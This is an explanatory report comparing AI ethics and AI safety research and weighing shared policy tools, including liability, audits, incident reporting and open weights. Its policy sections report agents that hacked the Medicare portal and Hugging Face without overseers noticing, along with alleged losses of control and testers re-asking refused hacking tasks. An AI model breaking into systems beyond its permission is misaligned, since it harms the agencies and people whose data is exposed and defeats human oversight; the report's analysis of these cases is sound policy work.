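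Research on present harms lost money in 2025 through cuts that were part of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes and had nothing to do with fear of extinction. AIP's *The Week of April 21, 2025* (2025) reported that the US National Science Foundation had begun that month to cancel grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion or to fighting misinformation. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported more than 380 cancelled projects at that stage. One was a computer scientist's study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others aimed to help people detect deepfakes.

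Rich funders could still harm the ethics camp indirectly by drawing away its potential staff. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to consider higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. A graduate who could either audit housing algorithms or test frontier models will find far more well-paid posts in the second field, and a group that depends on $500,000 grants can't easily match the pay. This loss would not appear in the funding totals. There is therefore little evidence that concern about extinction has taken grants away from work on present harms, but it is plausible, and still an open question, that it attracts people who would otherwise have done that work.

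## Do AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on the same problems?

If a graduate tests frontier models instead of auditing housing algorithms, the loss to the ethics camp depends on how different the two jobs are. Someone who studies whether AI tests measure what they are meant to measure may be useful to both camps. Several teams have tried to measure how much the research overlaps by sorting thousands of papers into "AI ethics" and "AI safety" and comparing the two groups.

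AI ethics research matches the ethics camp fairly well, but AI safety research is much broader than the existential-risk camp. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on which topics belong to the field. AI safety includes both people who fear human extinction and engineers who want image-recognition software to work on blurry pictures.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research published by 1 November 2023. They searched two research databases for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers linked by citation to 11 influential ones. They narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour.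 In a later summary, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy, and argued for seeing AI safety as the newest branch of safety engineering, after fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

The search method made this result likely. "Robust" is an engineering term, and the databases leave out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where researchers concerned with existential risk publish much of their work. The review shows that a lot of AI safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it does not reliably show how much research on extinction exists.

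A newer count of conference papers supports the same conclusion. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society research institute used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their definition of safety was narrower and centred on highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total to 6.4 per cent and overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters studied how models work internally, how to break their safeguards, or how to train them to behave as intended. Some of those researchers may well have been worried about extinction, since someone who fears that a model will deceive people has good reason to study how it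 works internally.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made the most detailed comparison in their 2026 paper on the divide. They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything presented since 2018 at FAccT and at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Safety research has no comparable conference, so for the 1,780 safety papers they expanded their earlier collection with work from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other sources, including MIRI, Redwood Research, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

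The two halves of the study are not quite alike. Everyone in the ethics half chose to submit a paper to an ethics conference, while many people in the safety half were solving technical problems and may not have seen themselves as on any side. The most common label from the study's list of safety risks was "suboptimal modelling choices".

Each paper received scores from 1 to 4 for engagement and integration. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. Integration measured how far it brought both fields' concerns into one framework. Treating 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores. Nineteen papers had no full text online and received no scores.

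| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's outlook. One ethics paper, for example, argued that fears of loss of control assume AI systems work, when many in use do not. In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper puts the concerns of both fields side by side without discussing where they conflict. The study's example is an experiment in aligning a language model by having members of the public deliberate on how it should behave. Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly and still building something that both fields can use. Gyevnár and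 Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, though they accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and that separate communities may pursue ideas that a forced merger would dilute.

Only 163 papers fell into the three rarer modes: 72 coexisting, 59 bridging and 32 confronting. The other 95.4 per cent were disengaged. The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but low scores are not evidence that anyone refused. A paper on circuits inside a neural network may have no reason to mention discrimination, and a paper on biased credit scores may have no reason to mention superintelligence. To show that the figure is unusually high, someone would have to measure how often other neighbouring fields, such as computer security and privacy law, discuss each other's positions.

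"Radical confrontation" is a strong label for some of the papers it covers, such as a fairly mild philosophical reply to the claim that language models cannot hold beliefs. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 26 ethics papers were. The 2023 quarrel took place in open letters, interviews and social media posts, and little of it appeared in the research.

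Safety papers mentioned ethics more often (40 per cent) than ethics papers mentioned safety (25 per cent). This explains most of the difference in bridging, because among papers that mentioned the other field, the bridging rates were close, at 5.4 per cent for safety and 4.8 per cent for ethics.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna assigned the scores. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had initially put in a rarer mode and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. Initial agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The two researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores are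 not an independent check on the model because the researchers had read its reasons.

The sample of 100 disengaged papers was also small. Even if the model had been right about every paper in the sample, it could plausibly have misplaced up to 3 per cent of the full set of disengaged papers. That is about 100 papers, which is large compared with the 163 it found. Disengagement would still be above 90 per cent, but the split among the rarer modes is much less certain.

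### Where the research meets and where it does not

The fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Nearly a third of the bridging and confronting papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Many bridging and confronting papers also dealt with reward modelling, a safety technique in which developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions to train another. Bridging papers apply such techniques to ethical questions, such as whose preferences should count, while confronting papers express doubt that any single target could represent people who disagree with each other.

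Researchers in both fields also doubt that evaluations prove as much as their users think. Among the 163 papers in the rarer modes, about three-quarters of those from each field discussed this concern. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. A safety paper found that tools meant to detect whether a language model treats a statement as true might be detecting something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.

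Researchers in both fields also worry about weak governance, including conflicts between jurisdictions and a lack of common standards. Ethics researchers mainly want governance to establish who is accountable and who must pay for harm. Safety researchers are more interested in keeping systems reliable from design to use. Their research on explaining what AI systems do differs in a similar way. An ethics researcher might ask what explanation would have let a Dutch parent contest a fraud score, while a safety researcher might look for the parts of a model that produce a deceptive answer. Some of the mathematics is the same, but an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to the parent.

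The two fields are furthest apart on technical robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or malicious. A fifth of the disengaged papers covered robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confronting papers did. At the disengaged rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have. This may be partly because people who compare two fields' positions tend to write essays or policy proposals, which seldom contain a new method for training a model.

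Papers in the rarer modes were somewhat more likely than disengaged papers to discuss discrimination as a risk, but less likely to offer techniques for reducing it. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people who write about both fields often mention the other field's concerns without contributing to its practical work.

Silva and Oduro found a starker contrast. In their study, 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. Some of this gap comes from their definitions, which treated ethics as research on harms to people and did not count catastrophic risk alone as a social harm. Their figures on evidence are more informative. About 1 per cent of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with 9.8 per cent of ethics papers, and 0.4 per cent used audits, compared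 with 4.9 per cent. Both fields relied mostly on automated measurements. Many safety researchers also examined the internal workings of models or designed attacks on them, but they seldom studied people or systems in use.

### Five openings for joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a second language model to group the risks and remedies discussed in the full text of the 163 papers into 15 themes. The model also classified whether each paper endorsed, qualified, contested or only described them. Of 1,254 such classifications, 71 per cent were endorsements and 1.4 per cent were outright objections. Nobody checked this analysis against an independent human reading, so the five openings drawn from it are better treated as informed suggestions than as findings.

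The largest opportunity for the two fields to work together is a shared account of what an evaluation can prove. Researchers in both already criticise tests for similar reasons, but the papers that discuss the problem most often belong to the coexistence group, meaning they don't engage with the other field's arguments. A common standard of validity would help researchers who test chatbots for racial steering as much as those who test them for help with biological weapons.

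Researchers could also study how safeguards interfere with each other. A filter that removes toxic language can make a model worse for marginalised groups, and making a system both robust and private is mathematically harder than making it one or the other. Silva and Oduro give further examples. Several papers found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented their results as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss a fault in its own methods.

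Technical work on open-weight models needs to account for both misuse and power. Safety researchers tend to ask what an attacker could do with a published model, while ethics researchers ask who controls a closed one and who can afford to use it. Better research could show which restrictions reduce misuse and how much they limit access, though it would not settle the political dispute over restricting such models.

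Little work across the two fields addresses the safety of many AI systems acting together, a theme in only six of the 163 papers. Individually safe systems may collude, or they may all fail at once because they share components. Such a failure could deny thousands of people a loan or disable a power grid, so both fields have a reason to study it.

The last opening covers public oversight and competition between developers. Of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields, 13 discussed oversight, including independent audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics did. Ethics researchers discussed it more often in their confronting papers, in 7 of 26. In papers from both fields, researchers largely agreed that racing weakens safety precautions. They disagreed mainly about whether companies and states could make credible promises to slow down.

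### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can study similar problems without working together, so Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

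Two researchers found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people from the same field. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would produce about half. They concluded that the divide lies in the structure of the research community as well as in its rhetoric.

However, the method exaggerates the separation because a joint paper counts towards both authors' labels, which automatically makes co-authors look more alike. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and by randomly rewiring the links between authors, but neither test corrects for this. The keywords are also debatable, since "explainability" is on the safety list although ethics researchers have long studied it. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

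Their measurements of the distance between researchers suggest a milder divide. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five links, so ethics researchers were about as close to safety researchers as to one another. By seven links, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

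Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence on a few people reflects how researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific authors connecting almost any large field.

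They recommend shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly. They want ethics researchers to use interpretability tools from safety research in audits, and safety researchers to use participatory methods from ethics when deciding which values a system should follow. They also want conferences to encourage joint papers and have mixed panels review them. They presented their work to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, and pointed out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

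### From shared topics to shared policies

*Bridging the Gap*, *Mind the Gap!* and *AI Safety for Everyone* agree that safety research covers far more than extinction and shares problems with ethics research, especially how to understand and supervise opaque systems. The two comparative studies also agree that few researchers make use of this overlap. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would normally provide, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote two of the three and reused the set of papers from one in the other. Both teams also wanted the two fields to work more closely together.

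None of the three studies treats the regulatory camp as a separate group. Law does appear, since FAccT and AIES publish papers on liability, audits and the EU's AI Act. But lawyers and officials produce much of their work as law review articles, guidance, technical standards and enforcement decisions, which these collections mostly leave out. Ethics and safety researchers could therefore agree on a better test for AI systems, only for inspectors to be unable to afford it or courts to reject it.

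Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out funding, the social life of the two communities and their members' moral and political views. They acknowledge that factors such as private funding and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation. A shared interest in reward modelling will not change the mind of someone who thinks effective altruist donors have too much power, or of someone who thinks extinction outweighs every other concern.

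Even researchers who study the same topic may want different policies. Two people may use the same method to look inside a model, one because she wants every rejected benefit applicant to have a legal right to an explanation, the other because he wants regulators to block the release of deceptive models. Each could regard the other's law as a waste of officials' time. People can also agree on policy without sharing a research topic, as Acemoglu, an economist, and Bengio, a computer scientist, did when they both signed the pause letter.

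## Which policy tools serve all three camps?

People who disagree about which risks come first can still want the same law. *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list from 2023, was an early attempt to find such laws. In it, the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, took up three proposals that others had already made. Two came from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, one of the ethics camp's main organisations, and the third came from the draft of the EU's AI Act.

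AI Now wanted the developers of general-purpose AI to be liable for harm, and unable to avoid that liability with a standard disclaimer. It also wanted officials to examine these systems throughout development, including the choice of data, rather than only after someone had built a product on them. The EU draft required that a person be able to overrule a high-risk system. The Center gave reasons from both sides for each proposal. Scrutiny of training data, for example, could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from artists' work without paying them. It might also help prevent goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

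The list was one side's interpretation of another side's work, and it counted slower AI research among the benefits of data oversight, which has no direct connection to bias or copyright. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* essay by Brauner and Chan, offered a better reason to expect agreement. The two doctoral researchers, who had helped write the extinction statement, argued that present harms and extinction risk share root causes: developers cannot make systems behave exactly as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them anyway. Their example was a health system meant to give care to the patients who needed it most, but which measured need by past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system underestimated how ill they were.

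That is a real case of goal misspecification, and it harmed people. But the same fix may not work for every system with this problem. The designers of the hospital's algorithm could replace spending with a better measure of illness, whereas nobody can yet identify the goals of a large general-purpose model well enough to correct them in this way.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They complain that the media call all of them "AI legislation". Words such as "audit" and "oversight" are nearly as vague. Two people who support audits still have to agree on scope (which harms the law covers), trigger (what makes an audit mandatory) and enforcer (who can act when a company ignores the requirement).

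### Developer liability

AI makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm, because one company may train a model, a second may build hiring software on it, and a third may use that software to reject applicants. One common answer is that whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should pay, a rule Curl and Rozenshtein include among their principles for designing AI laws. That would probably be the developer if a model helps someone build a weapon, since customers cannot retrain the model, but it would be the employer if an employer tells sound software to favour graduates of three expensive schools.

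Liability for AI harms serves the ethics camp by compensating victims, while the other two camps hope that the prospect of paying will make developers more careful. This incentive is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion would lose the same amount in a $500 billion disaster as in one ten times worse, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but insurers could not cover an existential catastrophe.

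The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, would help some people harmed by AI but not others. It treats software as a product, and claimants do not have to prove negligence. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or a breach of privacy does not count as damage by itself. A family physically injured by a defective AI system could use it, but the Dutch parents wrongly accused of fraud by the tax authority could not have used it to claim for discrimination. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has the opposite gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but that duty would not address a model that hacks a hospital. It also left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so victims could not sue under it. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March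 2026, its start date had been delayed to at least June 2026.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older areas of law, public nuisance, which lets the state act against a danger to the community without identifying an individual victim, and a statute against unfair and deceptive business practices. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it was watching them closely.

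These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. But the suit avoids one weakness of ordinary liability, because the state can ask a judge to order safer testing before anyone suffers a large loss. It offers less to people who want compensation. Legislators have found new liability rules harder to pass. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology companies successfully lobbied to weaken SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, and that it lost liability provisions in the process.

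### Independent audits

An audit checks whether a system, or the company that built it, meets a stated requirement. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each group, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

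Even auditors who look only for bias have to choose what to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein mention at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Suppose a fraud detector screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, with 200 fraudsters in the first and 100 in the second. In each group, it catches half the fraudsters, and half of its accusations are correct. Yet it accuses 100 of the 800 innocent people in the first group (12.5 per cent) and only 50 of the 900 in the second (5.6 per cent). The tool would pass an audit that checks the accuracy of accusations but fail one that checks the risk to innocent people.

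In an audit for dangerous capabilities, testers give a model tools and a difficult task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and see how far it gets, often after removing its safeguards. This takes computer security experts and access to the model before release, whereas a bias auditor needs records of real decisions and some knowledge of discrimination law. A system could pass either audit and fail the other. For example, a model that treats all job applicants equally could still be very good at hacking.

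Tests built for the existential-risk camp can harm the people the ethics camp wants to protect. Several of the 2026 incidents began when companies or government testers ran powerful models without their usual safeguards. An audit law therefore needs rules on how testers contain a model, as well as what they look for.

The evidence from New York is discouraging. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of its hiring law. The city's consumer protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company with weak human oversight, such as a person only nominally in charge of hiring, can therefore conclude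 that it needs no bias audit.

Audits of frontier models have the opposite problem. The auditors are highly skilled but usually need the developer's permission. METR, whose staff reviewed Anthropic's risk report, had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own models. The two kinds of audit could share a legal right of access, rules on auditors' independence and a regulator who follows up bad results, but they could hardly use the same test.

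### Incident reporting and the Medicare breach

A reporting duty requires a company to tell someone when its system causes harm or nearly does. Affected people learn what happened to them, regulators get evidence, and safety researchers see how models fail outside the laboratory. An Australian case shows why all three camps want such a duty and how much its wording matters.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails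 and text messages that a minister had tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

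Privacy is the least certain part of the case. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient-level records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The ethics camp can fairly object to the exposure. Australians cannot choose which agency holds their Medicare data, and for nearly three months nobody told them or their government that a company's experiment had breached a government system.

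Ordinary breach laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. Services Australia had not noticed this one, and OpenAI, which knew about it, was the intruder. The official inquiry led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

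The case is also clear evidence of weak control. After failing at one government site, an agent looked for a way into another, and nobody stopped it, although it was late morning in San Francisco. But the agent did not resist its overseers, who weren't watching it.

The table shows that a fixed deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The table uses an assumed discovery date of 12 August, but OpenAI may have known about the breach a little earlier.

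| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Compared with OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after discovery, as in EU data-protection law | 15 August | 26 days earlier |
| 15 days after discovery, as in California's SB 53 | 27 August | 14 days earlier |
| 30 days after discovery | 11 September | One day later |
| 15 days after the breach itself | 4 July | 68 days earlier |

With a 72-hour rule, Services Australia could have started to close the hole in its portal almost a month sooner, before someone with worse intentions found it. A 30-day rule would have changed nothing. No deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, and such deadlines slightly reward companies for not looking. A deadline that runs from the breach removes that reward but punishes companies for failing to report what they don't know. A short deadline from discovery,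 plus a separate duty to monitor agents, is probably better. The government also needs a staffed address for urgent reports, since even a prompt email could have sat in the public inbox.

California already had a reporting duty when the Hugging Face hack happened in July, but state officials said the hack fell below SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer are also reportable, if they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators who worried about catastrophe had therefore written a rule that did not cover an early warning of one. The rule would also leave out most of the ethics camp's cases. A chatbot that steers Black homebuyers to poorer areas, for example, does so through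 thousands of ordinary answers, with no single incident to report, so regulators would need periodic statistics to detect it.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

Voluntary reporting seems to leave out a lot. OpenAI's public page listed 19 cases by mid-October. A month later, the California Attorney General alleged that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and some of the 80 may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell without a legal definition of an incident.

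### Disclosure about data and models

Disclosure rules, unlike incident reports, require information before anything goes wrong. The public might get a summary of the training data, the regulator the full test results, and a rejected applicant the reasons for the decision. Ethics researchers can use this information to trace bias and the unpaid use of creative work. Lawyers can compare what a company promised with what it did, which is the basis of a deception claim. Safety researchers want to know what a model can do and how its developer plans to control it.

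These groups need different documents. A list of websites in the training data is little help in judging whether a model can design a weapon, and a Dutch parent could not use a plan for preventing catastrophe to find out why a computer flagged her. Some information is also dangerous to publish, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, so under a sensible law regulators would see more than the public does.

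Disclosure makes broken promises easier to spot. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group needed no inside access because the commitment was public and it was easy to check whether the assessments had been published. It could not tell whether OpenAI had done the assessments without publishing them, or whether they were any good.

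Companies can also reverse voluntary disclosure. Developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The researchers revised their criteria in between, so the fall overstates the change in behaviour, but the figures show little sign of progress. Legal compulsion doesn't guarantee disclosure either. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

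### Human power to override

To overrule an AI system, a person needs to understand what it has done and have the time to consider it and the authority to change the result. The ethics camp wants this kind of oversight for decisions about people, so that someone can correct an unjust refusal. Lawyers want an identifiable official answerable for the decision. The existential-risk camp mostly wants people to be able to stop a system.

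The first kind of oversight often fails without anyone noticing. Officials at the Dutch tax authority still handled the highest-scoring applications, without being given reasons for the scores, although Brauner and Chan wrote that the authority had replaced human judgement with AI. Lack of time also weakens oversight. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and agreeing with the machine is always the quickest choice.

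Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington measured this tendency in a 2025 experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system's recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. They were not professional recruiters and had no careers at stake, so real reviewers may do better, but a law that merely requires a human reviewer is not enough. Removing the AI system is not always the answer either, since human decision-makers have biases of their own, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out.

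Stopping an agent is also harder because people may not know that it needs to be stopped. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI's staff presumably could have shut the agents down at any time, but that didn't help because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

A reviewer's override button and an emergency shutdown are therefore engineered very differently. But inspectors could test both in a similar way, by checking performance instead of paperwork. They could slip known errors into a benefits office's queue and count how many the officials catch. They could also stage a harmless escape at an AI company and time how long its staff take to notice and end it.

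### Who enforces what, and when

By late 2026 even the companies supported some of these tools. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome data breach rules (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules*, 2026). But a rule that applied only to breaches of personal data would not have covered the Medicare case if OpenAI's account is right, whereas one that applied whenever a model entered a system without permission would have.

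The Australian government has gone further and plans to legislate in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents, lists six duties under consideration, including security controls, rapid notification, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks. A new regulator could impose large penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The plan covers at least three of the five tools, but its scope suits the existential-risk camp better than the ethics camp. None of the six duties mentions discrimination. That omission may be reasonable, since the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* leaves most AI harms to existing laws and the agencies that enforce them. But this approach will work only if an anti-discrimination agency can also get test results from a model's developer.

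Enforcement can conflict with incident reporting, because a company that fears prosecution will disclose less. The PM&C review recommends looking at ways to support prompt reporting, and Bot Mutiny gives the example of legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Another recommendation is to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Safety researchers may accept more leniency in exchange for more information, while someone whose records a model has exposed may want a penalty. Aviation regulators often handle this by protecting people who report honest mistakes but not those who were reckless or hid what they had done, and an AI law could do the same.

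A regulator also needs people who can test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Information Age quoted Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asking the government, "Where are those people in the plan?" If the regulator can hire only a few dozen, it will have to decide how many should look for dangerous capabilities and how many for unfair decisions.

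## Where do the camps' policies work against each other?

A policy that helps one camp can hinder another for reasons besides a shortage of staff. Curl and Rozenshtein set out seven factors that lawmakers should weigh when designing an AI law, and warn that these often conflict. The factors include whether the law prevents harm or responds to it, how it affects the concentration of power, and whether anyone can enforce it. Encouraging open-weight models, for example, may spread power more widely while making it harder to keep dangerous abilities from attackers.

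A conflict between two policies is logical if no law could give both sides what they want. It is a design conflict if a better-drafted law could, and a resource conflict if the law could but nobody will pay for the staff. The two sides don't always come from different camps. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a joint letter asking the US Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits of advanced AI. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute (ARI, 2026).

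### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) lets anyone study or misuse the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe both effects in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Outside researchers can look for bias in an open model and check whether it behaves as its developer claims. A clinic can run it on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it, and new firms can build on it without paying to train their own.

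The ethics camp wants much of this. An open model also stays the same while someone studies it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial chatbot during an audit.

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and groups signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also said that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Many signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips or computing power needed to run open models.

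The case against open release starts from what a developer can do with a closed model: watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these options disappear permanently once the weights are public. Its testers met few refusals when they gave open models hacking tasks, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro did refuse, they asked again.

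Open release can also hurt people the ethics camp wants to protect. As Tse and colleagues note, anyone who runs a model privately can remove its watermarks, which makes forged pictures and recordings harder to trace. If a developer corrects a bias in an open model, the correction reaches only those who install it.

AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. It could grow again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, significantly below the newest closed ones.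 (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's US counterpart.) Keeping the best models closed therefore seems to give defenders some months to repair their systems, but no lasting protection.

A few months may be enough to fix software but not to prepare for a new disease. In its reply to the open letter, Anthropic agreed that open weights increase competition and customers' control, and said it had never advocated banning them. But it disputed that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, since its closed models compete with open ones, but its argument about timing is good.

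The policies are logically incompatible for any single dangerous model, because its weights are either public or secret and nobody can reverse publication. A developer could let selected auditors examine secret weights, giving the ethics camp much of the scrutiny it wants. But that would not help a small company build a rival product or free a clinic from depending on the developer.

### Licensing and concentrated power

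The existential-risk camp wants licences so that a regulator can stop a dangerous model before it does harm. Some of its members would also welcome fewer companies in the race. Regulators would then have fewer developers to watch, and each developer would have less reason to skip tests to beat a rival.

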